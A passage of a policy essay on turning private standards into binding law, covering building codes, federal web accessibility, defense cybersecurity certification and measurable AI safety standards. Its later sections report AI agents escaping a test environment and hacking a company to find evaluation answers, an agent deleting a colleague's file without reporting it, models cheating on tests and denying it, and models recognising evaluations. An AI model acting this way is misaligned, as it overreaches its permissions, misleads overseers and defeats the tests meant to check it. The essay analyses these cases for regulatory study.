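- **Amount copied:** UpCodes copied whole standards, but readers need all of a standard that is law. Even an optional appendix to A252 has a table for working out how thin a pipe's wall may be.
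- **Effect on sales:** The evidence was too thin to favor either side.

The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* that the court confused UpCodes's stated mission with what it does with the standards. An architect who needs A252 can use either copy for the same job. Restrepo acknowledged some overlap between the two audiences but did not consider it decisive. The ruling concerned only the temporary order, so ASTM could still win with better evidence.

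Standards bodies argue that they need the income from sales, which bring in about 70 percent of ASTM's revenue. ANSI told the court that if free copies reduced those sales, organizations might publish fewer standards or worse ones. Governments would then lose the free technical work that makes borrowing attractive. Pauley, the president of the National Fire Protection Association, which writes fire and electrical codes, similarly told Congress that no workable alternative would preserve the independence and quality of the present system.

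Supporters of free access reply that people cannot obey or challenge a law they cannot read. Tenants may need a building code to find out whether their landlord has broken it, and journalists may need it to check the work of city inspectors. ASTM offered a free copy to anyone who could not afford one, but the court found the process unclear and saw no evidence that anyone had used it for the ten standards.

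The publishers have a plausible argument but little evidence so far. ASTM could show that some subscribers had looked at the free copies, but not how many had canceled as a result. The court also did not know how much of ASTM's income came from standards that are law.

The slow pace of the law also protects publishers' sales. ASTM had already replaced nine of the ten standards that UpCodes posted, so engineers who wanted current practice still had to buy the new editions. Sales of individual standards fell sharply once newer versions appeared. If governments adopted each new edition immediately, the free copies would be current, and publishers could lose much more. A government that wants both fast updates and free access may therefore have to find another way to pay for developing standards.

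Congress is considering a compromise, the Pro Codes Act, which would let a standard keep its copyright after becoming law if the publisher put the text online for free. An earlier version failed in the previous Congress. House members introduced a new one in June 2025, and two Democratic and two Republican senators sponsored the U.S. Senate version, the *Protecting and Enhancing Public Access to Codes Act of 2026* (2026), in March 2026. A House subcommittee held a hearing in April, and the House bill was still in committee in June, according to *Pro Codes Act*, a summary on the legislation-tracking site PolicySoup.

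Standards bodies disagree about the bill. The fire protection association supports it, but Venneri, testifying for the engineering society ASME, opposed it because a single rule would favor some business models over others. Free posting could cost the publisher of an engineering standard far more of its income than the publisher of a building code, because a building code has a wide public audience, while only a few manufacturers may buy an engineering standard.

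The Association of Research Libraries opposes the bill for a different reason. It told the subcommittee that the bill would reverse the principle that nobody can own the law. Free viewing on a publisher's website would not necessarily let a library keep its own copy, or let a company such as UpCodes show the standard next to the local code that makes it binding.

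## The same route in software: web accessibility and defense cybersecurity

Federal agencies have also used contracts to make standards for software and data systems binding. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires agencies to buy technology that disabled people can use, and since 2018 its rules have relied on a private web standard. Defense contractors have had to meet a federal cybersecurity standard since the end of 2017. But compliance with both requirements has lagged, and in July 2026 the Defense Department suspended its plan to require outside inspections for many contractors.

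### How Section 508 borrowed the web guidelines

The closest software equivalent of A117.1 is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a membership body that develops web standards, published the first version in 1999. The guidelines explain how to build pages that work for people who cannot see the screen, hear a video or use a mouse. Each requirement has a level, from A (the most basic) to AAA, and governments usually require levels A and AA.

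Congress gave Section 508 its present form in 1998. It covers technology that federal agencies develop, buy, maintain or use, whether for their own staff or for the public. The Access Board writes the standards, which bind agencies directly, unlike its minimum guidelines for buildings. The Board wrote its own web rules in 2000, then replaced them in January 2017 with WCAG 2.0, levels A and AA, which it incorporated by reference. Agencies had a year to comply.

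WCAG 2.0 was eight years old by then. W3C has since published versions 2.1 (2018) and 2.2 (2023), but Section 508 still cites 2.0 because the Board used a static reference.

Some WCAG requirements are as easy to check as the slope of a ramp. For example, ordinary text must have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background. To calculate it, a tester measures the brightness of each color on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), adds 0.05 to both, and divides the larger number by the smaller. On a white page, gray text with a brightness of 0.18 passes with a ratio of about 4.6 (1.05 ÷ 0.23), while slightly paler text with a brightness of 0.20 fails with a ratio of 4.2.

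Other requirements need judgment. Every informative image must have a text alternative that "serves the equivalent purpose", so that a screen reader, a program that reads pages aloud, can describe the image to a blind person. If a county posts a photograph of a flooded road, software can detect whether it has a description, but a person has to decide whether "road" is enough or whether the description should be "Route 9 closed by flooding".

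### How suppliers declare conformance

A supplier usually declares conformance by filling in the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template, a form published by a technology trade association. The form lists the requirements, and the supplier marks whether the product supports each one fully, partially or not at all. The completed form, called an accessibility conformance report, is a self-attestation.

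An agency buying payroll software would compare these reports from several suppliers. If no product meets every requirement, the agency may buy the one that best meets them, but it must give disabled employees another way to get the same information. Agencies can also claim an exception if compliance would impose an undue burden or fundamentally alter the product.

These exceptions are hard to count. In GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report*, eight agencies reported a total of 979 current "best meets" exceptions, but about half of all agencies had no system for tracking them. About two-thirds did not keep the required plans for giving people access by other means.

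Agencies told GSA that suppliers' conformance reports were often inconsistent or unreliable, so an agency has to test a product to know whether it is accessible. Although 48 percent of agencies almost always put Section 508 requirements into their solicitations, only 30 percent almost always checked that what they received met them. Roughly a quarter rarely or never checked. GSA's leasing staff had made the same mistake with the Norfolk tax office in 1972.

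### What the government-wide assessments found

Congress now requires GSA to assess compliance every year. For fiscal year 2025, 60 agencies reported on whether their technology conformed and averaged 1.96 on a five-point scale, which GSA classes as low. Of the most viewed public web pages, 37 percent conformed fully, as did 41 percent of internal web pages, 37 percent of public documents and 45 percent of videos.

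Agencies reported better results for all the technology they had tested over the year, but they had tested only part of what they owned. Multiplying the share they had tested by the share of tested technology that was accessible gives a rough estimate of how much they knew to be accessible.

| Technology | Share tested | Share of tested items that fully conformed | Share known to conform |
|---|---|---|---|
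| Public web pages | 37% | 72% | 27% |
| Internal web pages | 53% | 65% | 34% |
| Electronic documents | 25% | 38% | 10% |
| Hardware | 4% | 83% | 3% |
| Software | 5% | 47% | 2% |

The 83 percent conformance rate for hardware is weak evidence of overall conformance because agencies tested only one item in 25, and GSA notes that agencies testing a narrow selection often report higher conformance. Still, many of the untested items may conform.

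In fiscal year 2024, only 23 percent of the most visited public websites and 20 percent of internal pages conformed fully, according to Federal News Network's *Five takeaways from GSA's latest Section 508 assessment*. GSA warns against treating the increase to 37 percent in 2025 as progress, because fewer agencies took part that year and fewer recorded a zero for lack of testing.

The agencies reported all these figures themselves. The figures are still more believable than the perfect compliance that agencies reported for their buildings in 1971, because this time the agencies admitted poor results. The true results could be even worse, since an agency has more reason to overlook a fault than to invent one.

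The most common faults on popular web pages included low contrast, which software can measure, and missing image descriptions, so the difficulty of judging conformance doesn't explain the low scores. GSA found that agencies with better testing and repair procedures tended to have more accessible technology, although the correlation was only moderate, and that better purchasing procedures made no noticeable difference. About 70 percent of agencies set no deadlines for fixing faults, but those that did usually met them.

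Only 12 to 17 percent of agencies, depending on the type of technology, asked disabled people to try a product before release. The 1961 ramp rule, by contrast, came from trials with wheelchair users.

### The 2024 ADA rule and its new deadlines

Section 508 covers federal agencies, so it did not help someone trying to pay a parking ticket on a city's website. The ADA already prohibited discrimination by state and local governments, but it had no technical standard for the web. The Justice Department proposed writing one in 2010, withdrew the proposal in 2017 and started again in 2023. On April 24, 2024, it adopted WCAG 2.1, levels A and AA, as the standard for state and local governments' websites and mobile apps.

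The rule also covers material that a government provides through a contractor. A city that hires a company to run its online payments must make sure the payment pages conform to WCAG, so thousands of local governments have a reason to require it in their contracts.

Four days before the first deadline, the department postponed both compliance dates by a year.

| Government | Original date | Current date |
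|---|---|---|
| Population of 50,000 or more | April 24, 2026 | April 26, 2027 |
| Population under 50,000, and special districts such as water authorities | April 26, 2027 | April 26, 2028 |

The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) explains the decision. School and university associations had complained of too little money and staff, and the department concluded that it had overestimated what governments could do in time. It had also expected technology to make the work easier, but found that generative AI could not yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale. Under the original dates, disabled people could have sued unprepared governments and recovered their legal fees.

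Accessibility groups replied that many colleges had already made good progress and that the rule followed 14 years of consultation. They also pointed out that governments did not have to take steps that would cause an undue burden. The department answered that a government would still have to spend time and money proving that defense.

The department also objected to the form of the standard. The rule cites the 2018 text of WCAG 2.1, a static reference, but that text links to explanatory pages that W3C can revise at any time. According to the department, those pages "alter the requirements", so a city could become liable without fair notice. This legal argument is weak, because the rule incorporated the 2018 text and W3C presents the linked pages as guidance. In practice, though, a city employee deciding whether an image description is adequate will probably consult the guidance, and a judge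 might too, so the static reference gives less certainty than it would if people could apply it on its own.

On May 21, 2026, the National Federation of the Blind, an advocacy group, sued over the delay. The group argues that the department should have asked for public comments first and that the decision was arbitrary, according to Jenkins and Vu (2026), lawyers who follow ADA cases. The suit also challenges a similar delay by the Department of Health and Human Services for organizations that receive its funding. The federation has asked the court to rule without a trial, and the case was still pending on November 10, according to *Title II Accessibility*, a guide for government lawyers.

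The new dates therefore stand unless the court overturns them. The department has also said that it may propose changing the rule's requirements, according to Coates' Canons' *Deadlines to Comply with ADA Web Accessibility Requirements Extended by One Year* (2026). Until the dates arrive, a blind resident can still sue under the ADA's general ban on discrimination, but has to persuade a judge that the website is inaccessible without a binding technical standard to measure it against. Tenants have had a similar difficulty under the fair housing law.

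### How a cybersecurity standard entered defense contracts

Defense contractors hold a lot of sensitive but unclassified information, such as engineering drawings of military equipment. In 2015 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published Special Publication 800-171, which sets requirements for protecting this information on contractors' computers. Its second revision has 110 requirements, such as limiting who can open sensitive files, keeping records of system activity and training staff.

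The Defense Department put the standard into a contract clause the same year and gave contractors until December 31, 2017, to comply. Contractors also had to include the clause in subcontracts with companies that would handle the information, so a small machine shop making one part for a missile could have the same duty as the company assembling the missile.

The clause used a dynamic reference, citing whichever revision was in force when the department invited bids. This raised no problem of private lawmaking, because NIST is part of the government. But in May 2024, when NIST was about to publish a third revision, the department told contractors to keep using the second. This made the reference static just before it would have had a large effect.

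### Why the department wanted outside assessors

At first, a contractor accepted the clause by signing the contract, and the department rarely checked. Its inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors did not consistently put the required protections in place. From late 2020, the department made contractors score themselves and submit the result before they could win new work.

A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it does not meet, depending on how serious the gap is. The lowest possible score is minus 203. A company that fails ten five-point requirements and ten one-point requirements scores 110 − 50 − 10, or 50, even though it meets 90 of the 110 requirements.

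The score made contractors' claims more precise, but it was still a self-attestation. The department developed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check them. The program has three levels:

- **Level 1** covers basic contract information. The company assesses itself every year against 15 simple requirements.
- **Level 2** covers the more sensitive information and uses all 110 requirements in the second revision of the NIST standard. Some companies may assess themselves, while others need a certificate from an outside assessor every three years.
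- **Level 3** adds further requirements for the most sensitive programs, and government staff do the assessment.

CMMC added very little to the security duties at Level 2. Its main purpose was to check whether contractors were meeting the duties they had already accepted.

### The rollout and its suspension

Phase I began on November 10, 2025, and allowed the department to require self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 in new contracts. Phase II, due on November 10, 2026, would have required many contractors to get outside assessments. On July 13, 2026, the department suspended Phase II and began a 60-day review. Wakeman (2026) reported in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* that self-assessments continue.

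The department was responding to complaints about the cost to small companies. When it wrote the CMMC rule, it estimated that an outside assessment would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years, not counting the security measures. It received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments on reform, and over half supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Most of the responses came from contractors affected by the program, so the sample was not neutral.

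The program also had too few assessors. It had around 100 in May 2026, and *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cites experts who said it needed thousands. The department had estimated that more than 76,000 companies would eventually need an outside certificate. With 100 assessment firms, each would have to certify about 760 companies every three years, or roughly one every working day. A contractor that met every requirement could have lost work while waiting for an appointment.

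In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer at the department, opposed loosening the standard. The suspension left all 110 requirements in place, so it most helped the contractors that had not met them. The shortage of assessors is a good reason to slow the schedule, but a weaker reason to stop the assessments.

During the suspension, the department relies on self-assessments and on evaluations by its own staff. In late October its task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the program's problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

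### How many contractors comply

The public evidence on compliance is poor, and much of it comes from companies that sell compliance services. One such company, CyberSheath, commissioned a 2022 survey of 300 defense contractors, in which 87 percent had scores below 70. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported that self-assessed scores had reached a record high by August 2026, but that contractors doubted the accuracy of their own scores. *Contractors’ CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) described two surveys from that month, which found that contractors were growing more confident while their ability to prove compliance lagged.

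These companies profit if contractors worry about compliance, so their figures may exaggerate the problem. But the contractors' doubts about their own scores are harder to dismiss, because admitting them brings no obvious benefit. Scores may have risen because of better security, more generous scoring or both, and the outside assessments would have helped to show which.

### What false-claims suits add

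A contractor that lies about its score risks losing the contract and being sued under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. An employee who knows of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was minus 142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it, and in March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million. In 2022 the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a suit brought by its former head of cybersecurity.

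Such suits give self-attestation some of the force that it lacked in federal buildings. An executive who has to sign a score each year has good reason to ask how the staff arrived at it. But the law punishes only knowing or reckless falsehoods, and an honest mistake can leave a system just as exposed. The government also depends heavily on insiders to report them. MORSECORP's score was off by more than three-quarters of the scoring range, yet it went uncorrected for over two years.

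### How software differs from buildings

A ramp that meets the slope limit on opening day will usually still meet it ten years later, but software suppliers may change their products every week. An agency can buy a conforming payroll program in January and find in March that an update has added an unlabeled button, which a screen reader cannot identify, while the supplier's conformance report still describes the January version.

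Cybersecurity has the same problem, because a contractor can connect a badly protected computer the day after an assessor leaves. Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, wants CMMC to depend less on assessments at a single point in time. Continuous checks would suit software better, but buyers would have to keep checking products after purchase, which most agencies already fail to do under Section 508. A standard for AI models would have this problem too, since developers update models after selling access to them.

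Software inspectors also have less certainty than building inspectors, because most building rules are measurements. Two competent testers can disagree about whether an image description is adequate or whether a company controls access to its files well enough. This makes outside assessment more expensive and gives suppliers more room to interpret the rules in their own favor.

In one respect, however, software is better suited to this route. An accessible entrance at a federal office doesn't help customers of a private theater across the street. But a software company that fixes its payroll program to win a federal contract can send the same fix to every private customer at almost no extra cost, and selling one version is often cheaper than maintaining two.

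### Whether private customers benefited

Private customers have probably gained something from Section 508, but the evidence is weak. They can read the conformance reports that suppliers prepare for federal buyers, and many use the same office software as agencies. A good test would compare products sold to agencies with similar products sold only to private customers, before and after the rules took effect. GSA's assessments don't make this comparison, but they do show that federal buyers often accept technology that does not conform, which limits how much private customers can benefit from federal purchasing.

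The wider web has improved only slightly. WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, scans the home pages of a million popular websites each year. It found detectable WCAG failures on 97.8 percent of them in 2019 and 94.8 percent in 2025. These figures suggest that federal purchasing has not made following WCAG normal practice for private websites. They are a poor test of Section 508's effect on the products agencies buy, because most of these sites have no federal customers.

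The benefit is even less certain in cybersecurity because the NIST standard applies only to the systems that handle the government's sensitive information. A contractor can save money by keeping that information on a separate network. For example, a manufacturer might protect its missile drawings carefully while storing a private customer's designs on an ordinary server.

Some contractors do seem willing to go further than the government currently requires. In a survey by Redspin, which carries out CMMC assessments, most respondents already had a Level 2 certificate or were still working toward one after the suspension, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. They may be doing so because they expect the requirement to return, and the survey did not establish whether their private customers' data was safer.

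## Which AI safety standards exist and whether compliance can be measured

Federal buyers could check a web page's color contrast or a contractor's cybersecurity score, though they often didn't. Most AI safety standards give an inspector much less to check. They describe how a company should manage risk but let the company decide how much risk is acceptable. Tests of the models produce numbers, but it is harder to set a legal limit on those numbers than on the slope of a ramp.

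### Standards for managing risk

The best-known American document is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. It is government guidance, not a voluntary consensus standard. NIST groups its advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A company that follows the framework makes someone responsible for AI risks, lists each system's risks, chooses ways to measure them and decides how to handle each one.

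NIST's framework does not specify how much risk is too much. Suppose a company builds an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, and lists "deletes a customer's files" among its risks. The company can follow the framework either by testing for this risk or by recording that it has no way to measure it. An inspector could confirm that the list exists, but not that the agent deletes files rarely enough, because the framework sets no limit.

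ISO/IEC 42001 has an origin more like that of A117.1. A joint committee of two international standards bodies wrote it by consensus, and the two bodies published it in December 2023. To comply, a company must adopt an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, and choose controls from a list and explain any it leaves out. It must also audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An outside auditor can then certify the company, usually for three years with annual checks.

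An auditor's certification is stronger than self-attestation, but it covers the company's management system, not its models. The auditor could fail a company for skipping a planned test. However, if the company ran the test, found that its agent deleted files in 5 percent of runs, and accepted that risk through its normal procedure, the auditor would have little basis to object.

### Developers' own safety frameworks

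Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Each company lists dangerous capabilities, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards for models that have them. To comply, the company has to test its models, compare the results with its own thresholds and have the safeguards ready in time. An inspector could check the records to see whether the company ran the promised tests and whether the safeguards were working before release. The inspector would find it harder to check whether the company was right to judge that a model's help was not yet "serious".

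The company also writes the rules and can change them. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Donald Trump on some common duties, called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. They also promised to hire independent auditors and have a board committee review the auditors' reports.

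Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the requirements for outside assessment as broad and notes that the White House announced no way to enforce them. With requirements this broad, two auditors could apply quite different tests. The signatories did consider making the duties law, and the accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

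### Tests of the models themselves

Governments and private companies also test models directly. The main US testing body is part of NIST. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The newest name follows Trump's campaign to make people call AI "super intelligence", or SI, described in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026). In recent NIST documents, "SI" means the same thing as "AI" in earlier ones.

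According to NIST, CAISI has published evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, and joint tests with its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute. Gray Swan, a private security startup, launched a public record of its test results, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, on subjects such as chemical weapons and cheating by AI agents.

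An inspector with access to the model and the tasks can repeat such a test and compare the results. But a developer can't comply with a test until someone sets a passing score, and neither CAISI's evaluations nor Gray Swan's rankings include one that developers must meet.

*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House has its own framework for evaluating frontier AI but decided not to release it publicly. Officials can test models against it, but an agency could hardly incorporate a secret document by reference.

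### What NIST published in 2026

NIST's new documents mostly concern how to test or protect AI systems, not what result is good enough.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | AI 800-2 | Running automated benchmark tests of language models | Draft |
| Early in the year | AI 800-3 | Statistics for analyzing test results | Published |
| August | AI 200-2 | A four-stage method for designing evaluations | Draft |
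| October | Key practices for incidents | Controlling agents during training and testing | Published, voluntary |
| November | SP 2400-102 | Terms for attacks on AI systems and defenses against them | Draft, comments until December 18 |
| November | SP 2400-801 | Evaluating "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using AI | Draft, comments until February 22, 2027 |

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices for sound, repeatable evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". NIST's August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, does not provide a common test. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that organizations use the framework's method to build their own evaluations. A bank and a hospital could therefore both follow it and get results that are not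 comparable.

NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) matters for developers' frameworks because many of their thresholds depend on how much a model would help someone do harm. If evaluators agreed on how to measure that help, an inspector could compare different companies' claims.

NIST also supports the kind of private process that produced A117.1. One of the three aims of its agent standards program is to help industry develop standards, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reports that a task group in NIST's consortium of outside organizations is working on a "zero draft" on AI testing. A zero draft is an early text that NIST can hand to a private standards body to develop further.

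NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is the document most like a set of building rules. It followed an incident in July in which a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

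The agencies advise developers to restrict agents to approved network addresses, route any traffic through a monitored gateway and build a way to stop agents quickly. An inspector could test the address restriction by trying to reach a blocked address from inside the test environment.

Other parts of the document are less exact. The agencies recommend that developers limit network access to a strict list "where possible", and don't specify how quickly developers should be able to stop an agent. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or test "highly capable" agents, but the agencies give no figure for how capable. An agency that wanted to make these practices binding would have to specify such details, as federal agencies did for the "appropriate number" of parking spaces in A117.1-1961.

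### Choi's objection to NIST's frameworks

Lawmakers like to cite NIST because it has a reputation for careful measurement. A 2018 Ohio law, for example, protects businesses from some lawsuits over data breaches if they reasonably follow a recognized cybersecurity framework, such as NIST's. In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, argues that this trust is misplaced because NIST's frameworks contain no concrete metrics or minimum requirements.

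Choi's main example is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A company using it describes its current protections and those it would like to have, choosing which items to include. One item advises companies to fix newly discovered weaknesses or record them as accepted risks. For details, NIST refers to a longer technical document, which lets each company decide how often to look for weaknesses and how quickly to fix them. One company might allow a day for fixes and another a year, and both could say they follow the framework. Choi therefore considers it "quite nonsensical" to use the framework as a threshold for legal liability.

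In 1965, Congress gave NIST the job of writing uniform standards for federal computers. Over the next ten years, NIST spent nearly four-fifths of its direct funding on this and published 27 standards, mostly on simple matters such as magnetic tape and codes for state names. It has since withdrawn nearly all its computing standards, with encryption the main exception. Choi (2024) concluded from this exception, in an earlier version of the article, that federal software standards work best on narrow tasks. By that reasoning, a rule on how developers must protect the files that contain a model is more likely to work than a rule that the model must be safe.

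The criticism is convincing for the frameworks but not for everything NIST writes. NIST's cybersecurity standard for defense contractors is specific enough that compliance can be scored, although the score reflects which protections a company has in place, not how well they keep attackers out.

NIST has raised a similar concern about AI. A recent NIST report found that AI standards often lack clear metrics, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*. The report proposes that standards developers explain how a standard should lead to particular results, so that others can check whether it did.

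### The case for process standards

Choi argues that if NIST, the agency with the most experience, gave up on uniform software standards, lawmakers should expect to rely partly on companies' own rules. Choi does not conclude that NIST should simply add numbers.

A badly chosen numerical standard can also do harm. Choi cites the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, who warns that a performance standard may not match the regulator's goal, and that companies may game it or neglect what it leaves out. For example, a developer might train a model to pass a test for cheating and pay less attention to other kinds of deception.

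A process standard can make a company look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. It also creates records that investigators can use after an accident. Inspectors can also use it to hold a company to its own promises. For example, if a developer's policy is to stop training whenever an agent leaves its test environment, an inspector doesn't need a national metric to determine whether training stopped.

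But a company that promises little can comply easily. Process rules can also turn into paperwork, a common criticism of the 2002 law that applied NIST's approach to federal agencies' own computers. A legislature could reduce both problems by requiring specific measures, such as an outside test before release and a written reason for accepting each serious risk. Without good metrics, a law probably couldn't require more than this across all AI systems, though it could set numerical limits for some narrower behaviors.

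### How many runs a 1 percent limit would need

Suppose a regulator requires that an agent cheat in fewer than 1 percent of runs, where cheating means taking a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example from Gray Swan's tests. An agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

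The inspector's simplest test is to run the agent many times and pass it only if it never cheats. An agent that cheats in 1 percent of runs has a 0.99ⁿ chance of getting through *n* runs without cheating. For 95 percent confidence, the inspector needs enough runs to bring this chance down to 5 percent or less. That takes at least 299 clean runs, which bring the chance down to 4.95 percent.

An agent fails this test if it cheats once. The inspector can allow one cheat, but then has to do more runs. The chance that the same agent cheats no more than once in *n* runs is 0.99ⁿ + *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, which first falls below 5 percent at 473 runs.

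Gray Swan's December 2026 results give realistic cheating rates to try in these tests. The last two columns show the average number of cheats if each model's true rate equals its measured rate.

| Model | Cheating rate | Expected cheats in 299 runs | Expected cheats in 473 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 12 | 19 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 24 | 38 |
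| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | 152 | 241 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 188 | 297 |

Either test would almost certainly catch the four models above the limit. But both would usually fail GPT-6.2 Astra too, even though its 0.8 percent rate meets the rule. It would have a 9 percent chance of 299 clean runs and an 11 percent chance of passing the longer test. To give it an 80 percent chance of passing while still catching a model at 1 percent, the inspector would need roughly 14,000 runs.

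A 1 percent limit is therefore much stricter in practice when the test is short. A model that cheated in 0.1 percent of runs would pass the 299-run test 74 percent of the time and the 473-run test 92 percent of the time. The regulator has to choose between paying for a long test and failing many models that comply.

### What the percentage leaves out

Even 14,000 runs would support a conclusion only about the tasks in the test. Gray Swan averages its results over 25 scenarios, so a rate of 0.8 percent could mean that a model cheated in 20 percent of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. A customer whose work resembled that one scenario would see the model cheat much more often than the average suggests.

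The scenarios may also miss a problem entirely. If a model behaves well on 99 out of every 100 kinds of task and always cheats on the other one, an inspector who picks 25 kinds at random has a 78 percent chance of missing the bad one, however many times the inspector repeats each. According to Executive Gov, NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. The two can differ, and evaluators have to calculate them separately.

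A legal limit would therefore need a scoping provision for tasks. A regulator might require one set of tests for agents that write software and another for agents that handle bank payments, each with enough different tasks to represent the real work.

The measured rate of cheating also depends on how much of it the inspector detects. CAISI built a tool that uses a language model to search the records of its own agent tests, and NIST reports that the search found two kinds of cheating. Some models had obtained information that gave away the solution, and others had exploited flaws in the automatic scoring. If an inspector's tools caught only half the cheating, a model with a true rate of 1.8 percent would be measured at 0.9 percent and meet the limit.

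Asking a model whether it complied is not a reliable check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most did not admit it.

### How quickly tests wear out

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that people could solve all the environments, while frontier models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

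If a regulator had decided in March to require extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 percent, no model at the time would have come close. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra would have needed the safeguards on one setup but not on the other, so the regulator would have had to specify the setup as well as the score. Once most new models scored near 100 percent, the test would no longer distinguish between them. If an agency updated its rules as slowly as HUD has, a regulation could cite an AI test for a decade after the test had stopped being useful.

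A safety test can still be useful when models score perfectly, since that is the result the regulator wants, but it becomes less reliable if models are trained on it. If the tasks are public, a developer can do this deliberately or by accident, and the model's score may improve while its behavior elsewhere stays the same. Ramp inspections don't have this problem, because a builder who knows exactly how the inspector will measure the slope still has to build it correctly.

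### Models that recognize a test

A new test can also give a false result if the model realizes it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

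A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently, so the figure does not prove that the institute's results were wrong, but it makes good results harder to interpret. A hypothetical model might recognize 96 percent of test runs and never cheat in them, but cheat in 10 percent of all other runs, including those in ordinary use. Its measured cheating rate would be 0.4 percent, well within the limit, and it would have a 30 percent chance of passing the 299-run test. A model that cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, whether or not it was being tested, would be safer in ordinary use but would have only a 9 percent chance of passing.

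Car regulators have had a similar problem. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected a laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers planned the deception, whereas an AI model could learn to behave better in tests without anyone intending it. Inspectors can similarly compare an AI model's test results with records of its real use, or make tests so realistic that the model can't distinguish them from real use. Real use is harder to score because nobody has prepared the correct answers in advance, and the records may contain customers' private information.

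### Performance targets, private tests and testing bodies

One proposed answer is to write the desired result into law and let the test change. Choi cites the cybersecurity lawyer Jim Dempsey, who wants regulators to set objectives with measurable outcomes. The 1 percent limit on cheating is one such objective. It could stay in force for years while inspectors replaced the test tasks, and developers could choose how to meet it.

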